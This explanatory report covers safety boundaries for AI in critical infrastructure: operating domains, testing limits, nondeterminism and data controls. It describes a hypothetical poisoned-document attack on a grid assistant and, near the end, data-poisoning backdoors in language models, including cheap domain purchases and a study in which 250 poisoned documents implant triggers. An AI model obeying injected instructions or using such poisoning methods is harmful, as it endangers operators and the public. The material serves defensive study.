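# Safety boundaries for AI in critical infrastructure: limits on data, software access and placement

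## Where does AI enter the systems that run critical infrastructure?

Critical infrastructure is the equipment and organisations that provide electricity, water, transport, communications and other services whose loss would endanger the public or the economy. Computers run much of it. The hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment are called operational technology (OT), as distinct from the office IT that handles email and billing. Engineers have used statistical models in OT for many years and are now adding machine learning, language models and AI agents.

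A wrong command in a critical infrastructure system can flood a valley or black out a city, so operators restrict the data their AI tools learn from and receive, control which other software the tools can read or command, and isolate them from control and safety equipment. How much these limits can achieve depends on the underlying machinery.

### One control loop

The basic unit of operational technology (OT) is the control loop, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes in its 2023 guide to OT security. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target, and an actuator such as a valve, pump or breaker makes the correction. In a waterworks, the loop might keep the water in a tank at three metres. If the sensor reads 2.8, the controller opens the inlet valve further and the level rises back to three metres. The controller is often a programmable logic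 controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives equipment according to fixed logic. Operators monitor the process on a supervisory screen, where they can also change the target.

A plant may also have a safety instrumented system, which is separate from the control loop and brings the plant to a safe state when the process crosses a limit. In the water tank, this system would have its own level sensor, logic and shut-off valve, and would act only if the water rose too high. Functional safety is the part of physical safety that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly.

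The Taum Sauk power plant in Missouri had a loop of this kind, without AI, and it failed in 2005. The plant pumped water up to a mountaintop reservoir and later ran it back down through turbines. Pressure sensors in the reservoir reported the water level to the PLCs, which stopped the pumps at a set height. The US energy regulator's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (FERC, 2006) traced the failure to the pipes that housed the sensors. Their fastenings had given way and the pipes had bowed, raising the sensors so that they read low. The last pump was set to stop at 1,594.0 feet, and the lowest stretch of the reservoir wall was 1,597.0 feet high. On the morning of 14 December, the sensors showed 1,593.7 feet, too low to stop the last pump, while the water stood at about 1,597.7 feet, above the lowest stretch of the wall.

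Two backup probes near the top of the wall were supposed to stop the pumps when water reached them, but both sat higher than the lowest stretch of wall. A software change also required both probes to stay wet for a full minute before the pumps shut down, because waves had caused false trips. The water went over the wall, tore a 656-foot-wide gap in the embankment and emptied the reservoir within 25 minutes.

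The PLCs ran their logic as programmed, but on a false reading. The backup signals ran through the same PLCs as the ordinary control, whereas NIST describes safety instrumented systems as often fully independent of ordinary control. The backup failed because of the position of the probes and the edited logic, though apparently not because of the shared hardware. FERC found that the plant had no formal procedure for testing changes to its PLC code.

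Accidents like this explain why OT ranks its priorities differently from office IT, where confidentiality comes near the top. NIST treats safety as the overriding concern in OT, followed by integrity and availability, then confidentiality. Integrity, which Taum Sauk lost, means that readings and commands are true and unaltered. Availability means that the process keeps running. Operators cannot simply reboot a treatment works, and they plan outages days or weeks ahead. Confidentiality still matters because network diagrams and logic drawings help an attacker choose a target. But NIST regards any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable, and the same test ought to apply to limits on AI, since a filter that holds back a genuine alarm is a hazard.

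### AI at each level of the plant

Engineers map industrial networks with the Purdue model, which runs from field devices at level 0 to business systems at levels 4 and 5. The fullest public account of where AI fits in the model is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote with partner agencies in the United States and six other countries. The table lists one AI use from the guidance for each level.

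| Purdue level | What sits there | An AI use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Sensors, valves and other field devices | Readings from the devices serve as training data for prediction models |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | A small, pre-trained model detects anomalies on the controller itself |
| 2 | Supervisory systems and screens for one process | A prediction model picks up early signs of equipment trouble and alerts the operator |
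| 3 | Site-wide supervision and the archive of past readings | A prediction model estimates when equipment will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents help with business processes, sometimes using data exported from the plant |

A level 2 tool might have caught a warning sign at Taum Sauk. Late on the evening before the breach, with both pumps running, the recorded water level took 20 minutes to rise one foot, instead of the usual seven or eight. The control system stored the figures but raised no alarm. A model trained on past pumping could have flagged them, but so could a single line of ordinary code comparing the rate of rise with its usual range. CISA advises owners to ask whether an established tool would meet the need before they turn to AI.

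The table reflects typical practice, with prediction models mostly at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, but it may already be out of date. In July 2026, the automation company Emerson (2026) announced five AI agents for its Ovation platform, which runs power and water plants. The agents work inside the operator's control, alarm and maintenance screens. One diagnoses why a steam turbine's start-up sequence has stalled and recommends a fix. Emerson does not assign the agents a Purdue level, but operator screens belong to level 2, well below the business networks.

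### Four kinds of AI, advisory or active

A prediction model takes in readings and returns a number or a label, such as tomorrow's electricity demand or "bearing likely to fail". ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, uses machine learning for forecasts. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) also describes systems that give control-room staff recommendations in real time.

A learned controller returns settings for equipment. Most current examples use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those whose results score well. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the chemical maker ENEOS Materials had adopted a learned controller for regular use after the controller ran a distillation column for almost a year. The task is hard for fixed logic. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that Yokogawa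 sponsored, explains that the process runs continuously and that shifts in temperature, feed and heat all affect quality and energy use.

Waterworks are trying the same technique. In Drayton Valley, Alberta, a learned controller adjusts chemical dosing through the day. Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations* reports possible reductions of 13% in chemical use and 15% in water wasted in cleaning the filters. According to WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, the supplier's best prospects are dosing, pumping and aeration, where costs are high. Its tool first takes in a plant's historical data, so it learns indirectly from the operators' past choices.

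A language model takes in text and produces text, usually with some randomness built in, so the same question can get different answers. An agent is software that uses one or more models to choose steps and carries them out, often by calling other programs. Agents are still rare in this field. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), a survey of AI for OT cybersecurity, found that 5.0% of respondents had agents in production and another 16.2% were running pilots. Only 11.9% had formally mapped which AI decisions could affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of operation. The survey's sponsors sell OT security products, and its adoption figures cover only security work, so they are weak evidence about agents that help run a plant.

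Advisory AI only informs people or recommends actions, while active AI directly changes settings or equipment. The kind of model does not determine how much control a system has. Emerson's agents are advisory because the operator keeps command, while Drayton Valley's much narrower dosing controller is active. CISA, which calls advisory systems "passive", urges caution with active ones because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. It also judges that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology (OT).

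AI that only gives advice can still do harm through the people who act on it. *SoK*, a review from the Australian science agency CSIRO (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), describes a hypothetical case in which an attacker compromises a document source used by a grid company's assistant. The assistant then recommends an unsafe switching action that looks procedurally correct, and an operator who is tired and short of time accepts it. Although the assistant cannot operate any breaker, the outcome is much the same as if it could.

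### Three kinds of boundary

A data boundary restricts the data a tool is trained on and the data it receives while running. A water utility that uses an outside company's language model to summarise maintenance logs might remove the network diagrams first. CISA recommends withholding sensitive data from AI models, especially externally hosted ones, to keep it secret. Keeping a tool's behaviour predictable requires a different kind of data boundary. For instance, an operator might let a dosing model act only on readings within the range of its training data.

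A software-access boundary limits which other programs a tool can read or command. CISA gives the example of a predictive maintenance system with read-only access to plant data. The system can recommend taking a generator out of service, but it cannot switch the generator off.

Isolation concerns where a tool sits and which network paths connect it to the plant. CISA prefers designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system and the AI system has no persistent connection back. An intruder who takes over the AI system then has no permanent route to the controllers. Engineers usually isolate systems by grouping equipment into zones and allowing only listed traffic through the connections between them, called conduits.

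A single mistaken permission setting is enough to turn read-only access into write access, but it cannot connect an isolated system because no network path exists. During normal operation, the two safeguards can look identical from the control room.

Thapa and colleagues use "bounded deployment" to describe an AI system whose owner deliberately constrains its authority, its connectivity and the reach of its consequences. The definition covers software access and isolation well, but it doesn't include data limits. There is a case for treating those separately, because they change what the model computes, while the other boundaries mostly change what its output can do.

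### Three senses of predictability

Operators want AI tools to be predictable, and the word has at least three meanings that matter here.

The first is repeatable output, meaning the same input gives the same result every time. PLC logic has this property and AI agents often lack it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on general-assistant and customer-service tasks, running each task five times. It scored each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, and so do five failures, because both are consistent. Four successes score 0.36, and three score only 0.04. Consistency was low across all the models, even with the randomness control set to zero wherever a model offered one. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding in the arithmetic and changing load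 on shared servers. These were not plant tasks, and a small prediction model on a PLC would probably be far more consistent. Repeatability alone also doesn't make a system safe. The pump logic at Taum Sauk was repeatable, and the reservoir still overflowed.

Another meaning is that the output stays within known bounds. The operator may not know which chlorine dose a controller will choose, but knows that it will fall between a stated minimum and maximum. The bound has to apply to the right quantity. At Taum Sauk, the stop setting limited the sensor reading, but the actual water level was four feet higher than the reading.

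The last is a known error rate under stated conditions. Suppose a fault detector checks 10,000 readings, of which 10 come from failing equipment. It catches 9 of the 10 and raises a false alarm on 1% of the healthy readings. Operators will see about 109 alarms, 9 of them real, and can staff the control room accordingly. These figures hold only within the detector's operating domain, the range of conditions for which its makers trained and tested it. Accuracy also falls as the plant or its data move away from the training data, which is called drift. Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" more narrowly, to mean whether an agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.

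Each boundary could help with some of these senses more than others. Data limits can help most with the known error rate, because they can keep a tool within the conditions it was tested under. They might also help with repeatability, because a fixed input format would remove variation in wording. Many of the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested did worse when the same instruction was reworded.

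Limiting an AI tool's software access helps keep its effects within known bounds. A tool with read-only access cannot send commands to equipment, though its recommendations may be as wrong as before. Isolation also helps by limiting which equipment a bad output or an intruder can reach, but it does not change the model's error rate. If the operator isolates the model by moving it from a shared cloud service to a dedicated machine on site, its outputs may also become somewhat more repeatable, because other customers' traffic no longer affects its calculations.

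## Why is testing an AI model not enough?

Testing works well for measuring how often an AI tool makes common errors. Engineers can tell from a few weeks of records whether a fault detector raises false alarms on 1% of healthy readings or on 5%. Dangerous failures are harder to measure because they should be very rare, and the rarer a failure is, the longer engineers must test to estimate its rate. At the failure rates expected of safety equipment, testing can take longer than the plant's lifetime, which is a large part of the case for limiting an AI tool from outside.

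### Safety integrity levels

Engineers grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), a scale from 1 to 4 in the international standard IEC 61508, with 4 the strictest. Each level is a range of failure rates, measured in dangerous failures per hour for equipment that works continuously. If the equipment operates only when something goes wrong, like the emergency shut-off valve on a water tank, the range is instead for the probability that it fails each time it is needed.

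An advisory annex to the standard lists how much failure-free operation existing software needs to qualify for each level. Daniels and Tudor reprint the figures in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022), although they dispute the method behind them. The table gives the figures for 95% confidence and converts the hours to years of operation on a single unit.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Years on one unit | Failure-free demands needed, for equipment that waits |
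| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million | 342 | 300 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million | about 3,400 | 3,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million | about 34,000 | 30,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion | about 342,000 | 300,000 |

### What failure-free hours can show

Suppose a tool fails dangerously at random, at an average rate of *λ* per hour. The chance that it runs for *T* hours without such a failure is e^(−*λT*), which drops to 5% when *λT* is about 3. So if the rate were above 3/*T*, the tool would get through *T* hours without a dangerous failure less than one time in 20. When a test of that length has no dangerous failures, statisticians call 3/*T* the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

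SIL 1, the lowest level, requires a failure rate below one in a million per hour. To show this, a plant therefore needs 3 ÷ 0.000001 = 3 million hours of operation, or 342 years on one unit running day and night. A hundred identical units would take about three and a half years, provided none of them failed.

The argument dates from two 1993 papers. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years on average to see the first failure. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who starts with no opinion about the software. After *t₀* hours without failure, that observer should give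 it a *t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*) chance of lasting another *t* hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, the observer should therefore give it a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and about a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000.

Daniels and Tudor think such figures are too optimistic, because they assume that the software has the same chance of success on every run. Their counterexample is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failing by the end of 28 February 2020. The 3/*T* rule would then have put its failure rate below one failure in about 11,700 hours, but the program would have failed the next day. Littlewood and Strigini similarly warn that their own methods work only if the test conditions resemble the conditions of use. The hours in the table are therefore better read as a minimum.

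### Ways around the arithmetic

Hardware engineers reach very low failure rates by duplicating parts, but Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can check whether duplicated software fails independently, as this method requires. Suppose three separately written programs vote on each output, and each fails once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. If the true rate of joint failure were more than three times higher, at one in 10 million hours, testers would need over 1,000 years to have a reasonable chance of seeing one. Butler and Finelli also cite an experiment in which failures were common enough to count. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Three AI models trained on the same plant's archive would probably share some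 mistakes too.

A good track record doesn't help much. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded on all *n* of its past projects, an observer with no other evidence should expect the next to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that probability is 92%, far below the confidence a safety case needs.

Speeding up the test is more promising, at least for slow tools. A program that makes one decision an hour makes 3 million decisions in 3 million hours, and a simulator that handles each in a tenth of a second would finish in three and a half days. Butler and Finelli consider similar cases but set them aside because the systems they are concerned with take in ten or more inputs a second. Many AI tools in a plant are much slower, so the difficulty for them is the quality of the simulation rather than the number of hours.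 The simulated cases have to come up about as often as they would in the plant, and someone has to judge whether each answer was right. For example, a simulator that didn't model sensor pipes coming loose could have run Taum Sauk's pump logic indefinitely without producing an overflow.

Work on learned components has mostly tried to make better use of the available evidence. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) argues that machine learning makes heavier reliance on operational testing inevitable, but accepts that such testing alone cannot establish extreme reliability. It proposes conservative Bayesian inference, which counts evidence gathered before the road tests while guarding against optimism. This method gives enough confidence for moderate reliability targets, but extreme targets require very strong earlier evidence. Littlewood and Strigini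 had already found that to claim a typical life of a million hours after only a thousand hours of testing, an assessor must more or less believe the claim at the outset.

Such a strong belief about a learned model is hard to justify, since no engineer wrote its behaviour line by line. A belief about the equipment around the model is easier to justify. For example, an engineer who can show that no command from the model reaches a certain valve does not need to estimate how often the model would misuse the valve.

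### Why test results expire

A test result describes how one version of a tool performs in one set of conditions, and drift changes those conditions. Suppose a maintenance crew replaces several pumps, and the new ones vibrate differently from those in the training data. The fault detector described earlier gave about 109 alarms in 10,000 readings, 9 of them real. If its false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 3%, operators will see about 309 alarms in the same number of readings, still with 9 real ones, even though the model hasn't changed. CISA advises operators to set minimum levels for performance and safety, and to return to the plant's non-AI systems if the tool falls below them.

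According to Daniels and Tudor, a reliability figure holds only for the software version tested, running on the same hardware with the same pattern of use. After any change, including an update, the count of hours starts again unless engineers can justify carrying over the old data. They cite the Ariane 5 rocket, where a small change in operating conditions from Ariane 4 had a catastrophic effect on the software's behaviour.

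This is a severe restriction for AI products that suppliers update often. If a new version arrives every three months, each version can collect at most about 2,190 hours on one unit. Even with no failures, that record could not support a claim of fewer than one failure in 730 hours, or roughly one a month. Pooling the records of a hundred plants would improve the figure a hundredfold, but only if the plants were alike in the ways that affect the model's performance.

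### Different answers to the same question

Passing a test also means less if the tool might fail the same test tomorrow. A setting called temperature controls the randomness in a language model's answers. At zero, the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so the same question should get the same answer every time.

In practice, AI models often give different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero, a setting that should make the answers identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports an experiment that sent a large Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992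 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

The cause is the way computers round numbers. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the processor adds numbers. That size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's traffic can slightly alter the model's calculations. This changes the answer only where two tokens are almost equally probable, but once one token differs, the rest of the answer may differ too.

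The birthplace example is harmless, but if the rarer wording had been an unsafe switching instruction, a tester who asked once would have missed it 99 times out of 100. By the same rule of three, the tester would need to ask that one question about 3 ÷ 0.008 = 375 times for a 95% chance of seeing the unsafe instruction.

Setting the temperature to zero is still worthwhile because it reduces variation in a model's answers. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts on two small models. At temperature zero, distinct outputs made up about 24% of runs for one model and 9% for the other, while at 0.7 almost every run gave a new answer. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, likewise treats temperature zero as greatly reducing variation without eliminating it.

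Full repeatability is possible, but it slows the model down. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the repeatable version took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its own version. *GYROval* (September 2026) found that commercially hosted models still came with no guarantee of repeatable output. An operator that needs that guarantee will probably have to run the model on its own machines and keep those machines the same, since *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that changing the number or version of the graphics processors can also change the answers.

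### What staged testing offers

Testing is still useful. CISA recommends starting on purpose-built equipment, with simple simulations that allow quick changes. Engineers might test a learned controller that doses chemicals in a waterworks by simulating a thousand days of storms, dirty inflow and broken sensors, and discard any version that overdoses. Virtualised controllers (software copies of the plant's PLCs) speed up this testing where the physical effects don't matter.

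The next step is hardware in the loop, in which real control equipment runs against a simulated plant. The dosing controller would send its settings to an actual PLC, while a computer supplied simulated readings. This can expose faults that don't appear in a pure simulation, such as a command that arrives too late or a data format that the PLC misreads. In CISA's scheme, operators should do enough of this testing before they move the tool into production for further tests.

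Engineers can add a stage in between that CISA does not describe, in which the tool runs beside the plant without controlling it. The tool receives live readings, but its commands only go into a log, which engineers compare with what the operators or the existing controller did. The tool's mistakes pose no risk to the plant, and the data contain all the noise and gaps of real operation. This is close to the real job of an advisory tool, but it leaves out an important part of an active tool's job, which is responding to the effects of its own actions. For example, if the tool logs a command to raise the dose at nine o'clock, the readings at ten won't show how that dose would have changed the water.

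If a model runs beside the plant for a full year with no dangerous command in the log, that supports a rate below one dangerous command in about 2,900 hours, or one every four months. The same limit applies to the controller that ran the ENEOS distillation column for almost a year. Even a flawless record of that length is little evidence about failures that should happen at most once in a century. Staged testing works well for finding faults, measuring common errors and establishing the operating domain.

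### Laboratory conditions and plant conditions

Researchers also usually run tests against attackers in conditions unlike those of a plant. This is a main finding of the CSIRO review, published in August 2026. Thapa and colleagues screened 250 records, mostly from 2015 to January 2026, and kept 226, including academic papers, government reports and industry documents. They read these against 50 questions, ten on each of five topics: new capabilities for attackers and defenders, routes of compromise, the spread of failures between systems, who holds control, and capacity to respond. In a second pass, they compared the assumptions of the research with the constraints infrastructure operators work under.

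Researchers tend to assume that they can repeat experiments offline and inspect the model, and that attackers have limited means. But operators run plants continuously, with short windows for testing, old equipment, incomplete readings and suppliers who reveal little about their models. A defence that needs frequent retraining or full access to the model may therefore perform well in published experiments but be unusable on site. Thapa and colleagues derive five criteria for judging whether a security technique will remain useful under these constraints.

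| Criterion | What research usually examines | What an operator needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection-to-containment latency | The detector's accuracy and speed | The whole time from unsafe behaviour to containment |
| Explainability and interpretability | Which inputs influenced an output | Grounds for trusting, overriding or abandoning a recommendation under time pressure |
| Adversarial robustness | One type of attack on one model | Safety when several attacks and faults combine |
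| Supply-chain risk mitigation | Signatures and records of origin | An inventory of components and a quick way to roll back a suspect one |
| Incident response | Monitoring and procedures adapted from office IT | Ways to quarantine a model, preserve evidence and keep the service running |

The change of viewpoint can matter a lot for the latency criterion. Suppose a detector flags a bad command in two seconds, the operator takes four minutes to interpret the alert, and a supervisor takes five minutes to approve a shutdown. Doubling the detector's speed would save one second of the roughly nine-minute response, while blocking the command automatically would save nearly all of that time.

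The review is a qualitative synthesis, and its criteria have no numerical thresholds. The evidence is also uneven, with 157 sources assigned to new capabilities but only 23 to the spread of failures between systems, where isolation should help most. Thapa and colleagues still recommend bounded deployment as the default for high-risk or irreversible actions.

### Boundaries need testing too

A boundary is also equipment, often with software in it, so someone has to show that it works. Littlewood and Strigini address this kind of problem with "assumption coverage". Engineers design the system on an assumption, for example that a command gateway blocks every request to open the drain valve. They separately estimate how likely the assumption is to hold and, to be cautious, count every case where it fails to hold as a failure of the whole system.

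Adding a boundary is worthwhile when it is much easier to assess than the model. For example, a learned controller might have a separate shut-off behind it. Thirty thousand failure-free hours (about four months on ten units) would show that the controller issues a dangerous command less than once in 10,000 hours. Three hundred successful trips on a test rig would show that the shut-off fails less than once in 100 demands. If the two fail independently, a dangerous command gets past the shut-off less than once in a million hours. Each of the two test results has 95% confidence, so the combined result has at least 90%. Showing the same rate with 95% confidence by testing the controller alone would take 3 million failure-free hours. Runtime assurance, in which a simple checker can overrule an AI controller, relies on similar reasoning.

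Independence is again the weak point. As Butler and Finelli pointed out, no feasible test can confirm it at these failure rates, so engineers have to argue for it from the design, using separate sensors, logic and power. The backup at Taum Sauk had its own probes, but they were higher than the lowest part of the wall, so water would have spilled over before reaching them even if the probes worked perfectly. A survey of the wall could have revealed this quickly. Littlewood and Strigini favour separate, simple safety subsystems partly because their designs are easier to evaluate. They also cite British nuclear guidance of the time, which never allowed a safety case to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

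The argument is much weaker when the boundary is another learned model, such as a language model that screens requests or an input check trained to recognize normal readings. Its error rate may be as hard to establish as that of the tool behind it, and it can also drift.

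## What does limiting the training data achieve?

Operators limit training data to keep plant information secret and a model's behaviour predictable, and the two aims sometimes conflict. If ten water utilities pooled their fault records, they would probably get a better fault detector, but an intruder could then steal all ten sets at once.

### Keeping plant data secret

CISA asks operators to protect equipment inventories, operating sequences, and network and logic diagrams because they stay valuable to attackers for a long time. At Taum Sauk, someone with the wall survey, the probe heights and the PLC settings could have worked out that a false level reading was enough to overtop the reservoir.

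Process readings, such as pressures, voltages and flow rates, go out of date faster. A single tank level reveals very little, but months of readings can show when a plant runs at full load, how it reacts to disturbances and, in a chemical works, perhaps how it makes its product. CISA warns that training a model on these readings can prolong their exposure, because the model may retain them in statistical form.

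Training adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers it calculates with) until its outputs fit the data, so those outputs can reveal the data. Suppose a model predicts a pump's power use from its flow rate. Anyone who can query the model at every flow from 0 to 100 litres per second can redraw the pump's performance curve, even if the plant has deleted the original readings. *AI Data Security* (May 2025), joint guidance led by the US National Security Agency, uses the term "model inversion" for attacks that work back from a model's outputs to its training data. It recommends that operators generally classify an AI system's output at the same level as its input. The model file presumably needs as much protection as the data it was trained on.

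Pooling data in one place makes it a more valuable target for theft. CISA points out that attackers can use centralised operational data to plan a more precise attack on physical equipment. NSA suggests federated learning, in which each site trains a model on its own records and a central program combines only the resulting models. It also describes differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of noise so that outsiders cannot easily tell whether a particular record was in the training data. The noise makes the model somewhat less accurate, and a fault detector would probably lose the most accuracy on rare faults, since they have the fewest records.

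CISA advises operators to know where their training data is stored and to keep it under their own control. They should ask whether a vendor's product can run on site, or at least without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud. If data leaves the site, the contract should specify where the vendor will store it, how it will be transmitted and encrypted, and whether the vendor may train on it. A foreign vendor may have to obey its own government's orders about the data. Contract terms are useful but protect data less than on-site storage does, because an operator can't easily check whether a vendor has trained on its readings, and removing those readings from a trained model is much harder than deleting a file.

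Staff can also bypass these limits by pasting a logic diagram into a public chatbot. Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* cites a 2025 IBM study in which 20% of respondents reported a data breach involving AI tools that employees used without approval. The figure covers businesses in general, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens in plants. An approved language model on the plant's own machines would at least give staff less reason to use a public one.

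### Defining the operating domain

To make a model more predictable, engineers should write down its operating domain before they choose the training data. The domain of a dosing model for a waterworks might be water between 2 and 22 °C, flows of 50 to 200 litres per second, a stated range of cloudiness and one chemical.

The training data needs to cover combinations of conditions as well as the range of each quantity. If engineers divide five quantities into four bands each, they get 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. A year of hourly readings has 8,760 rows, about 8.6 per combination on average, but most rows will fall into a few ordinary combinations and many others will have none. Snowmelt, for example, might bring cold, cloudy, fast-moving water for only one week in the year. If that week is missing from the archive, the model can receive readings that are each within range but in a combination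 it was not trained on, and its output may be unreliable. Engineers can find these gaps by counting the rows in each combination. They can then collect more data, or remove the combination from the domain and use a live input check to stop the model from acting there.

Rare faults are harder to cover. Suppose a site has 20 pumps, each of which develops a certain bearing fault about once in five years. A three-year archive will contain about 12 examples. NSA recommends keeping training and evaluation data separate, so the engineers might train on eight and test on four. Even if the detector catches all four, this is weak evidence that it is reliable, because a detector that misses half of all such faults would catch four in a row one time in 16. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of them, the engineers would need to see it catch 29 in a row, which would take more than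 seven years at four faults a year.

Engineers could fill the gap with simulated faults, though CISA cautions operators against depending on synthetic data. They could also use records from other plants and accept the risks of pooling data. Often the most sensible choice is to leave the fault out of the tool's stated domain and keep the ordinary vibration alarm. CISA also stresses that experienced operators need to help prepare the data, since they may remember a dangerous condition that the archive never captured.

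This case for operating domains is based on arithmetic and engineering judgement. CISA and NSA give no measurements from plants to show how much a defined domain improves predictability.

### Recording where the data came from

Provenance is the record of where each piece of data came from and who has changed it. The NSA recommends keeping this record in a signed ledger that people can add to but not edit. It also recommends hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. If someone alters one reading, the file no longer matches its hash. Anyone who makes a legitimate revision signs the new version. The NSA also advises checking the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, stopping the run and auditing the database.

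A matching hash shows that a reading has not changed since someone recorded it, but the reading may have been wrong from the start. The false water levels at Taum Sauk would have passed every hash check. The record therefore needs to include calibrations, sensor replacements and changes of unit. If a new flow meter reports in cubic metres per hour instead of litres per second, a flow that used to appear in the archive as 100 appears as 360.

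Provenance records are probably most useful after something goes wrong. When engineers discover that a sensor was faulty from March to May, they can use these records to find every model version trained on its data from those months, remove that data and retrain.

### Frozen models and updated models

A frozen model keeps the same parameters between approved updates. The argument for freezing is based on the limits of testing. Daniels and Tudor maintain that a reliability figure holds only for the version tested. If they are right, a model that learns from the plant's data every night becomes an untested version after each nightly update.

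The argument against freezing a model is drift, which NSA calls natural and expected. CISA tells operators to "continuously update and refine AI models with new OT data" to reduce false alarms and missed faults, and NSA also wants regular updates. But CISA also wants models validated in simulation before deployment, and NSA considers verification and validation necessary each time new data or user feedback enters a model. An operator can freeze the model in use and still follow this advice by training each new version away from the plant, testing it and then swapping it in, with the old version kept ready in case the new one performs poorly. Letting a model learn during operation without testing the result follows the advice on updates but not on validation.

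Operators also have to decide how often to update the model. Suppose each update has a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault that the approval tests miss. The annual risk is then 2% with one update a year, about 8% with four, and about 22% with twelve. A plant that changes slowly might therefore update once a year, while an outdated model is a greater risk for a plant that often changes its equipment or raw materials. A sensible compromise is to update when the measured error rate passes a set limit, rather than whenever new data arrives.

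Automatic learning is also a security problem. The NSA's rule of thumb is that drift is usually slow and attacks usually cause abrupt changes, but replacing several pumps can change the readings overnight, and a patient attacker could alter them a little each week. A sensor that slowly works loose also looks like drift, and a model that retrains on its readings every month may come to treat the error as normal. With a frozen model, the gap between prediction and reading would keep growing until someone investigated.

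### How many bad documents it takes

Data poisoning means planting examples in the training data to change what a model does. A common aim is to create a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a trigger phrase appears. Testers are likely to miss the backdoor in ordinary tests because they don't know the trigger.

An operator that builds a small prediction model can inspect its whole training set, but cannot do this for a language model bought from a developer. Developers first pretrain such a model on a vast collection of text, mostly from the web, and then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples. Some web datasets are lists of addresses, and an attacker can buy expired ones and replace the pages. According to NSA, control of enough pages for an effective attack often costs about $1,000, and for one dataset as little as $60. NSA advises asking developers to certify that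 their data contains no known compromised material, though a certificate cannot cover malicious data that nobody has found.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document was made of ordinary text, a trigger and a run of random tokens. The backdoor counted as working if the trigger made the model produce gibberish.

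The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. Results were similar in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

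This casts doubt on NSA's advice to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that such dilution works only under some conditions. The unwanted behaviour in its fine-tuning runs was answering "Michael" in German. Training programs process examples in batches and adjust the model after each batch. With 500 poisoned examples, extra clean data weakened the effect once the average batch held less than one poisoned example. With 1,500, the peak rate of the behaviour stayed between 42% and 62%, even with 400,000 clean examples. However, Souly and colleagues found that a long stretch of purely clean training after the poisoning slowly weakened a backdoor.

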